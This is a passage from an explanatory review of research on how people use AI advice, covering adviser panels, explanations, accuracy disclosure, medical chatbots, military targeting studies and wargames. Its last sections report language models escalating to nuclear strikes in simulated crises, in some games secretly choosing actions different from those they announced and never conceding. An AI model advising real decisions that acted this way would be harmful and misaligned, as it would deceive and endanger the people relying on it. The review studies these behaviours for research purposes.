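A second AI is easier to find at short notice than a second expert. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether more AI advisers lead to better decisions. They recruited 348 people, mostly to compare panels of one, three and five advisers. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would want a second date. They made an initial prediction, read each adviser's verdict and reasons in turn, and then answered again.

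Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent in the income task and from about 64 to 68 per cent in the dating task, with no clear difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not measurably better than one in any task.

Agreement within the panel strongly affected whether people followed its advice. When all three advisers agreed on an answer that differed from the participant's first one, people accepted right advice in 54 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the task, but refused wrong advice in only 21 to 42 per cent. When one adviser dissented, people accepted right advice from the majority in 31 to 46 per cent of cases and refused wrong advice in 60 to 75 per cent. A single dissenter therefore eased the pressure to conform but also led people to reject more good advice. Panels of five that split three to two lowered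 people's confidence without improving their answers.

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. But agreement can look like stronger evidence than it is. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers all learned from the same data, and an organisation that buys three products built on one model could get the same mistake from all three. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that someone could use many AI agents to manufacture a majority.

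Each extra adviser gives an officer more to read. The officer could take in "two of three say hostile" at a glance, but would have little time to compare three sets of reasons. Tsuchiya and Baba tried giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone with 88 of the participants, and found no measurable difference in accuracy.

### Explaining the advice

Explanations are the most commonly proposed way to help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested explanations in five experiments with 1,403 students and human-resources employees. Participants played recruiters who checked 16 two-page résumés against a list of criteria. Half the candidates were suitable, and the AI's advice was right 75 per cent of the time.

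In the first two experiments, people had 45 seconds per résumé and were told that the advice came from either a colleague or an AI. The stated source made little difference, and employees followed wrong advice much as students did. The other three experiments compared plain AI advice with explained advice. In two of them, the explanation was a heatmap that coloured the words that had most influenced the AI. In the last, it was a set of bar charts showing how far the candidate met each criterion. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, and its last two columns combine plain and explained advice.

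| | No advice | Plain advice | Explained advice | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé | 70.6 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| Bar charts | 72.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

People given wrong advice scored about 10 points lower than people given no advice, and explanations did not measurably reduce the drop. The drop was just as large when people had as long as they liked, so time pressure can't be the whole reason. People who saw bar charts with wrong advice were more confident than people who had no advice, even though the charts should have made some errors obvious. For example, a chart could show that a candidate met every criterion when the advice was "unsuitable".

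An explanation shows the reader which facts the AI used, but the reader still has to check whether those facts support the conclusion, which takes time. Some of Cecil and colleagues' participants found even the heatmaps overwhelming.

Other evidence is less discouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues' update tentatively links explanations to larger gains. Berger and colleagues also compared their tree with 16 versions of explained advice. The tree did better in 11 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people alone did little better than guess. Expert dermatologists gained nothing from explanations. Explanations may therefore help in particular tasks, but they are an unreliable general remedy for wrong advice. Payment combined with feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants more.

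### Disclosing how good the adviser is

Telling people how often an adviser is right takes only seconds. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants earned money for picking the honest one, and a random guess would be right a third of the time. After reading five transcripts and making their own choices, they saw an AI's choices and could switch.

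The researchers selected the AI's answers so that each participant's adviser was right 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and told only some participants how accurate theirs was.

| Adviser's accuracy | Effect when people didn't know the accuracy | Effect when they knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worse than their own first choices | No longer worse |
| 40% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance | No improvement |
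| 60% | Better | Better |

Telling people an adviser's accuracy helped most with the worst adviser, because they had expected it to be much more accurate. It made little difference with the best adviser, which was about as accurate as they expected. Each adviser covered a different set of five transcripts, and participants found the 20 per cent adviser's set especially hard, so comparisons between advisers are less reliable than comparisons between people who knew the accuracy and people who didn't.

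Disclosing a system's accuracy helps only if the figure applies to the decision at hand. The warning system described at the start classifies about 95 per cent of aircraft correctly, but the officer would learn more from being told that one warning in 51 is real. A general accuracy figure would also not show how accuracy differs between clear and cluttered radar tracks.

### Alerts that say "look here" and instructions that say what to do

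An adviser can also point to a problem without proposing an answer. In *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two approaches with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important and left the player to find a move. They also played without help.

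Players did better with either instructions or alerts than with neither. Instructions improved the immediate move more than alerts did, and players made it quickly, but they made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, which they played without help. Alerts made players slow down and think, which improved both the immediate move and the later ones. Expert players got more than 70 per cent of the benefit of instructions from alerts alone, while less experienced players gained less from alerts.

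Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to lost engagement, because a player who is given a move hasn't worked out the position behind it. Another possible reason is that the best move leads to a position the player can't handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong model recommends the move that is best if the best follow-up moves come next. If the player can't find them, a simpler move may lead to a better result. Similarly, a ship's system could recommend a manoeuvre that works only if the crew carries out four further steps correctly.

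Alerts slow people down because they still have to find the answer themselves. Poulidis and colleagues therefore favour reliable instructions when speed matters more than reflection, as when a pilot must turn at once to avoid a collision. An officer with three minutes to make a single decision has less reason to worry about later decisions than a commander at the start of a long engagement. The chess AI was exceptionally accurate. With a less reliable adviser, a wrong instruction could do more damage than a needless alert, though frequent false alarms are also risky.

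### When good advice does not reach the user

In most of these experiments, the adviser already had the facts of the case, but a person who consults a chatbot has to supply them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered, randomised study of laypeople who used chatbots to decide how urgently to seek medical care. The large language models did well when they worked through the cases alone, but the people who used them did not.

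Excess trust alone can't explain this gap, because users would have done as well as the models if they had received and accepted every answer the models gave when working alone. Either the conversation produced worse advice, or users failed to act on good advice. For example, a user might leave out an important symptom, or the chatbot might mention the right course of action among several others and the user might pick the wrong one.

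Researchers can't identify which of these failures occurred by looking only at the final decisions. Suppose the right advice appears in 90 of 100 conversations and users follow it half the time, or it appears in 50 and users follow it nine times in ten. In both cases, 45 people act on the right advice. The first group needs reasons to take the chatbot more seriously, while the second needs a chatbot that asks better questions. Warning the second group against trusting AI would make their results worse.

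Researchers can tell the failures apart by scoring three things: the model's answer to the full written case, the advice that appears in each conversation, and what the user decides. A replication with a newer model needs all three scores. Researchers would learn little about users from a higher score on the written cases, since the models in Bean and colleagues' study had already done well on them. A newer model may help users more if it notices missing information and asks for it.

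A deadline leaves less time for those questions. The officer's system avoids part of the problem because it receives the radar track directly. The legislator still faces the problem, because an AI asked to summarise the bill's main provisions may answer accurately but omit the renewal clause.

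## Experiments on soldiers and civilians judging threats

Researchers have also tested AI advice on tasks closer to the air-defence officer's, in which people judge whether something is a threat or whether to attack it. Some experiments found that people gave up correct judgements when a machine's advice contradicted them. Others found that military personnel were reluctant to act on a machine's advice. Researchers therefore disagree about whether soldiers will trust AI too much or too little, partly because they measure trust in different ways.

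### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated drone strikes. Participants judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and decided whether to kill it. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds. They reversed most of the decisions the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

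A robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and participants trusted the most humanlike of several on-screen robots only slightly more than the least humanlike.

Participants' final decisions were right about half the time, but they did not know that the robot's advice was random. If it had been right nine times in ten, people who were right seven times in ten would have done better by deferring to it. They mistakenly assumed that an unfamiliar machine was more accurate than they were, even when they were thinking about killing someone.

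### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would trust it about as much as it deserves. The second prediction draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

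The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by looking at its wings and tail. They first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged ten more, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

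After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, and randomly chose whether its recommendation would be right. They also scored each participant's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with AI and experience of using it. The table shows how often their statistical model predicts people would change an answer after advice from an AI.

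| Measure of background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

There is little evidence for the right-hand side of the curve. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients predict a 16 per cent chance of changing an answer only at a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9 the model predicts about 19 per cent, so the best-informed people in the sample would change their answers about as often as the least informed.

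The location of the peak is also uncertain. In the raw averages, people changed their answers most often when their score was near the average of 0.22. In the model, the peak is at about 0.42, higher than most participants scored. Reliance rises and then falls in both analyses, but the people most at risk are different in each.

The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Whether a change corrected an error is better evidence of judgement. Among participants who had done badly when practising the task, those with little background in AI corrected an error in about half of the changes that affected accuracy, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background. This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps people use advice well, though only for people who were poor at the task.

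Most participants were poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing between the two possible answers to each question would have produced 2.5. Following a random adviser does not make someone who is guessing less accurate on average, but it could make Holbrook and colleagues' participants less accurate, because they were right about 70 per cent of the time before they heard from the robot.

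People who got every practice aircraft right changed 18 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. People were more likely to follow a well-tested human than a well-tested AI, but more likely to follow an AI still in testing than a human still in testing. They changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both the time available and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

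### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets training to become US Army officers at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

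| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, after adjusting for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public, in both the adjusted and unadjusted figures. The adjusted figures are higher mainly because they are shares of only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, while the unadjusted figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The uncertainty ranges for the adjusted figures, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

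Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were equally averse to AI, but their figures do not establish this. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total of easier rounds with AI advice. The "aversion" figure therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI was right and the person had already given the same answer, so there was no advice to reject.

Suppose, for example, that cadets and the public each receive correct advice on 100 aircraft and keep their first answer on 89, which gives both groups the same aversion score. If cadets were right at first on 77, as often as in practice, they had 23 mistakes to correct and left 12 uncorrected. If the public was right at first on 52, it had 48 mistakes to correct and left 37 uncorrected. Cadets would then have rejected about half of the corrections they were offered, and the public about three-quarters.

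Military training may explain why cadets were harder to mislead, but Kahn and colleagues accept they can't prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the public came from nine countries and took it in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 the researchers contacted) and received a small amount of course credit, so they may have taken the test more seriously.

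The difference remained after adjustment for background in AI, attitudes to AI, accuracy in practice, age and sex. None of these factors reliably predicted who followed wrong advice. The result does not support the idea that knowledge of AI protects people from this error, although the analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of reliability. Relying on such evidence would be sensible in practice, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right.

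A cadet could also have done well on this test by ignoring every recommendation. Advice that is right half the time can't help someone who is right 77 per cent of the time alone, unless they can tell when it is right. But the same approach would waste most of the benefit of a system that was right 95 per cent of the time.

### A replica of a real targeting system

The officer must decide whether to fire as well as identify the aircraft. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to that choice. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses to select targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

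According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead of the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was strongest when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to consider the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

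Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

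A reader commenting on Schneier on Security wrote that the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data behind the recommendation, and that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary were more likely to approve strikes. If this summary is accurate, approval depended partly on who was deciding, as well as on the evidence and its source.

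### Did explanations improve the decisions?

Getting people to accept AI advice as often as human advice doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Suppose participants approve 70 of 100 proposed strikes when the information comes from human officers, and 55 when it comes from an AI. Explanations then raise approval of the AI's proposals to 70, which closes the gap whether or not the 15 extra strikes are justified. The explanations have helped if all 15 are justified, but they have done great harm if all 15 are on civilian homes that the AI has mistaken for military sites.

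The comparison also treats trust in human officers as the standard. If people approved 80 per cent of unjustified strikes proposed by officers and 70 per cent of those proposed by an AI, they would appear averse to AI even though they accepted most of its bad recommendations. People who trust AI less than humans may therefore still trust both too much.

Explanations would clearly have improved decisions if participants had approved more of the AI's justified strikes and fewer of its unjustified ones. Researchers could test this by putting known errors, such as an out-of-date address, into some of the target files and recording approval of sound and faulty files separately. In Cecil and colleagues' recruitment experiments, explanations did not measurably reduce the damage from wrong advice, so more detail may not help people find errors.

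Some reluctance to approve strikes may be desirable, since wrongly killing civilians can be far worse than missing a legitimate target. Participants were most reluctant to rely on the AI when civilians faced the greatest danger. But if their doubts about the AI were unfounded, they would have refused some strikes they should have approved.

More caution about each target may not mean fewer strikes either. Shereshevsky points out that a process run by people might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. If commanders approved 80 per cent of the first group, they would order 80 strikes a year, but if they approved only 40 per cent of the AI's targets, they would order 7,300. These approval rates are invented, but they show why an experiment on single decisions can't measure the effect of AI on a whole war.

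### What senior officers want from AI

Cadets will not hold senior commands for many years. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint design, in which people rate descriptions that vary in several ways at once, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters.

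Officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally powerful enemy. Each description varied nine features:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- what it was for
- how precise it was
- how much control humans kept
- how many civilians died
- how many friendly troops it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
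- which other countries used it

Officers rated nine such descriptions from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.59 for the least precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise, a difference of a little less than half a point on the original scale. Average trust was also higher when the AI gathered intelligence (0.68) or was used for protection (0.66) than when it carried out strikes. Officers also preferred AI that left humans some control, was subject to international regulation, limited casualties and helped the mission succeed.

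Lushenko had also expected officers to trust ground-based technology more, and to trust AI more if adversaries used it. Neither feature was among the main influences on their ratings.

The survey shows what officers say they value, which is useful to anyone designing a system for them, but it can't show whether they would follow the system's advice at the right times. The officers knew how many people had died and how much the AI had helped before they rated it, whereas a commander must decide whether to trust the system before learning either. They were rating a technology used in a war, and no AI advised them on a decision of their own. Strategic deliberation may be more like the legislator's task than identifying aircraft is, but these ratings are little evidence of how an officer or a legislator would use a recommendation.

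### Too much trust or too little?

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that commanders will approve whatever an AI recommends. The same concern has shaped policy. Kahn and colleagues note that a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce automation bias. A draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against it. If personnel distrust good advice, a policy aimed only at automation bias could make them distrust it more.

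The experiments do not settle the dispute, because each compares something different.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Decisions before and after random advice | People gave way to the robot too often |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets' and civilians' responses to right and wrong advice | Wrong advice misled cadets less often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approval of strikes based on AI or human information | People approved fewer strikes when the information came from AI |
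| Lushenko | Ratings of different AI technologies | Officers preferred precise technology under some human control |

Training plausibly explains some of the difference. People who have practiced identifying aircraft give better first answers and have more reason to defend them. Training could also teach them when a system tends to fail, which would help them reject bad advice without rejecting good advice. None of these studies randomly assigned people to training, so they can't show how much it contributes.

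People don't always distrust a machine when a decision is morally serious. Participants in the drone simulation were deciding whether to kill and still deferred to the robot. A preference for not acting when unsure may better explain why people sometimes reject an AI's advice. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Someone who prefers inaction will seem to distrust an AI that recommends a strike but trust one that recommends holding fire.

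Researchers could test this by having the AI argue against some strikes that human analysts support. If people distrust machines, they would discount the AI's advice whether it favours or opposes a strike. If they are reluctant to kill, they would resist its advice to strike but accept its advice to hold fire. The air-defence officer needs to know which explanation is right, because holding fire may be the deadlier mistake when the ship is under attack.

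Answering before receiving advice is not enough to prevent overreliance, even though it gives people a judgement of their own to defend. Participants in the aircraft tests and the drone simulation all answered first, yet most aircraft answers stayed the same while most contested drone decisions changed. It probably matters more whether people can check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had a guide that could show them the right answer. In the targeting experiments, the human officer or AI supplied the information the decision depended on, so anyone who doubted the source had less other information to use and good reason to refuse the strike.

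Urgency is the least tested explanation. The aircraft tests allowed only seven or ten seconds, but they did not compare this with the same task without a time limit. The targeting results concern the source of the information, the amount of detail and the expected collateral damage. They don't show whether the same personnel would have been as cautious if a missile were three minutes away.

Experience with a system could also turn distrust into overreliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A soldier may show the aversion found in *Black Box Warfare* when first using an AI in an experiment, but become complacent, as critics fear, and stop checking it after six months in which it is nearly always right.

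### What a survey scenario cannot reproduce

Surveys can't show whether the prospect of blame would make officers more or less careful in combat, because a wrong answer in a survey kills nobody and leads to no inquiry. Fear of blame could make officers more cautious, but they could also blame the machine. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the concern that personnel will take less care to avoid mistakes if they can blame their technology for them. Skitka's students who made more errors with their aid were also more likely to say that it let them off-load responsibility.

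Participants also know that researchers are watching them, and a soldier who knows that a study is about AI has a reason to show independence from it. Another reader of Schneier on Security suggested that being watched may have made the Israeli personnel more careful, and contrasted the findings with reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong.

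The aircraft tests also differ from real air defence in the number and pace of decisions. Participants made ten judgements in about 12 minutes, and every aircraft required one. An air-defence crew may watch harmless traffic for weeks before a real threat appears. Long periods without an incident can encourage errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure those errors, because participants had no chance to change an answer when no advice came.

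The scenarios also limit participants to keeping or changing an answer, or approving or refusing a strike. The officer could instead make another radio call, turn the ship or ask a colleague to look at the radar track. These options may matter more than how much the officer trusts the AI, because the officer can use them to find out whether the advice is right before anyone has to act on it.

Finally, people answering a survey are not acting under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. An operator following those procedures might approve a bad recommendation to strike despite privately doubting it. The strike would go ahead, even though a survey of the operator's attitudes would show no excess trust in the AI.

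## Wargames and crisis simulations

In a wargame, people take the roles of decision-makers in an invented crisis, choose what to do and face the response. Researchers use wargames to study events too rare to observe, such as a confrontation between nuclear powers. They record what players choose and why, but there is seldom a right answer to score the choices against. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) designed the US-China crisis in *Human vs. Machine* so that no option, including doing nothing, was best.

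To measure an AI adviser's effect, organisers would have to run the same crisis many times and give the adviser to only some of the teams. That takes many experienced players, because each team produces only one decision. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, enough for only 48 teams. If half of those teams had an adviser, researchers would have a four in five chance of detecting its effect only if it raised the share of teams choosing to strike from 50 per cent to about 85 per cent or more.

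Other games have given AI a different role. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games from early 2023 in which players with at least ten years' experience knew different amounts about a rival power's AI. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) gave the same Taiwan Strait crisis to a human committee and to GPT-4. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés played against an AI adversary. None of these games compared players with an AI adviser to players without one, and no published game from 2026 appears to have done so.

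### The Carnegie exercise

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. The workshop used a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as its scenario and brought together experts on technology and on the region. It offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

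The experts immediately asked about the AI system behind the proposals. They wanted to know why it recommended each action before they trusted it, and to compare its advice with the views of the people around the table. The AI became "just another voice in the process" for the group to question.

Chivvis and Kavanagh accept that AI could save time by gathering and summarising information. But its output gives people more to weigh and authenticate, and AI used by others can cause further delay. Their scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could create public pressure for a tougher response before anyone exposed it. The experts also struggled to interpret China's intentions when they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had chosen its moves.

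Some of this delay is avoidable. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend hands-on training so that officials learn how a system works, and where it tends to fail, before a crisis begins. But officials can't find out in advance why the system will recommend a particular action during the crisis. Similarly, a legislature could test how reliably an AI summarises bills, but someone would still have to check its summary of an emergency bill.

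Delay can improve a decision if the group uses the time to question assumptions or consider another option. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI could encourage this by arguing against the favoured plan. But if everyone defers to the AI, it could discourage such questioning. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The agency that owns the system could also gain influence, so an assistant built by the Defense Department might tilt the discussion towards military options.

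These effects are plausible, but the workshop didn't measure them. Chivvis and Kavanagh don't report how many experts took part or how long they took to decide, and no comparison group worked without the assistant. The experts had come to discuss AI, so they may have questioned it more than officials would in a real crisis.

### Fast plans from the Nellis trial

The US Air Force measured speed in a 2025 trial called DASH 3, hosted in Las Vegas by a unit from Nellis Air Force Base. Six companies and one Air Force team brought AI tools, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The task was to produce courses of action (sequences of steps that carry out a commander's intent) for problems such as moving aircraft to new bases.

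Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account. The AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard. The 90 per cent figure that also circulates comes from the Air Force's description of the AI as "up to 90% faster", which doesn't quite match these times, since they imply a reduction of about 95 per cent.

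The comparison favoured the AI in several ways. Henley's article compares the best tool with typical human performance and gives no viability rate for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most participants were specialists in air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

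The company behind the best tool had also carefully reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a real emergency, someone would have to do that work quickly or beforehand. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

The trial also didn't compare decisions made with and without the AI's plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the output was "about 80% solutions" and that using the tools had increased her trust in them. An article in War on the Rocks warns that officers may trust polished plans they didn't build and can't easily check, and that more persuasive writing could make a weak assumption harder to spot.

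On the trial's figures, accepting the best AI tool's plans unchecked could still be sensible. If officers checked plans written by colleagues and rejected nine in ten of the bad ones, about one in ten of the remaining plans would be bad, compared with three in a hundred unchecked AI plans. The AI would lose this advantage if messier data raised its share of bad plans to about one in ten, and officers who had stopped checking might not notice the change.

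The Air Force's standard is whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, but a plan that meets it may still be a bad idea. The experts in the Carnegie workshop instead had to decide how far to go in using force. Researchers studying that question have mostly tested what AI models choose when they play national leaders themselves.

### Early games with AI players

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight countries in each game. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

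They gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The table shows the results for the neutral scenario, which began without an attack.

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions, excluding nuclear | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
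| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

All five models escalated at the start, and none moved reliably towards de-escalation later. GPT-4-Base chose nuclear strikes far more often than the others, but it had not received the training companies use to make models follow instructions and avoid harm.

The average escalation score can mislead because it adds up every action, so 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. GPT-4 took no violent action, but it took roughly three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat and scored more than twice as high, even though Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. A government choosing an adviser would care more about the rare nuclear strikes than about the average.

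Unlike Rivera and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues had human players to compare with the language models. Their 48 teams played advisers to the US president during a stand-off between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Each team chose a response and the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the scenario, the weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team chose again. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with each model simulating the discussion and decisions of a whole team.

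The researchers compared each model's choices with the experts' on 21 possible actions. They found no measurable difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, but they could have missed some differences because there were so few human teams. After a cautious first move, human teams chose aggressive actions in 65 per cent of second moves, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models.

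Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) says the study found that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, but the study's results are more mixed. Simulated discussion made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive and brought them closer to the experts, which implies that without discussion they were less aggressive than the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts with longer discussions.

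The models were also poor substitutes for a group of people. Their simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed. Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no measurable difference to the decisions. An official who asked one of these models how a more cautious team would respond might therefore get much the same answer as for a less cautious one.

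### Frontier models in nuclear crises

Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

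| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, caused by a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

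The deadline affected GPT-5.2 most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline, counting both sides of a game against itself, and in all eight with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may behave very differently when its instructions mention a time limit. An official seeking urgent advice would probably mention the deadline, so tests without one could fail to show how the model would respond.

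These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think, so the models were not under the kind of time pressure the officer faces. A player who is losing on the final turn has little to lose by escalating. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also found that a fixed end pushed model players towards simultaneous escalation. Payne acknowledges that the deadline and open-ended games used different scenarios, so other differences between them may account for part of the change.

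The rules of Payne's game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated than its opponent, although nuclear fighting weakened both sides' forces. Human experts might also have used nuclear weapons under these rules, but no people played the game. The results are therefore better evidence that the models can adopt ruthless strategies than that they are more warlike than people.

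Researchers also don't know where the escalation comes from. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have learned it from writing on international relations, which covers how conflicts grow more than how they end. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is still unknown.

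### Changing the instructions

Users may be able to reduce escalation without knowing its cause. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. They changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and added short instructions to its prompt.

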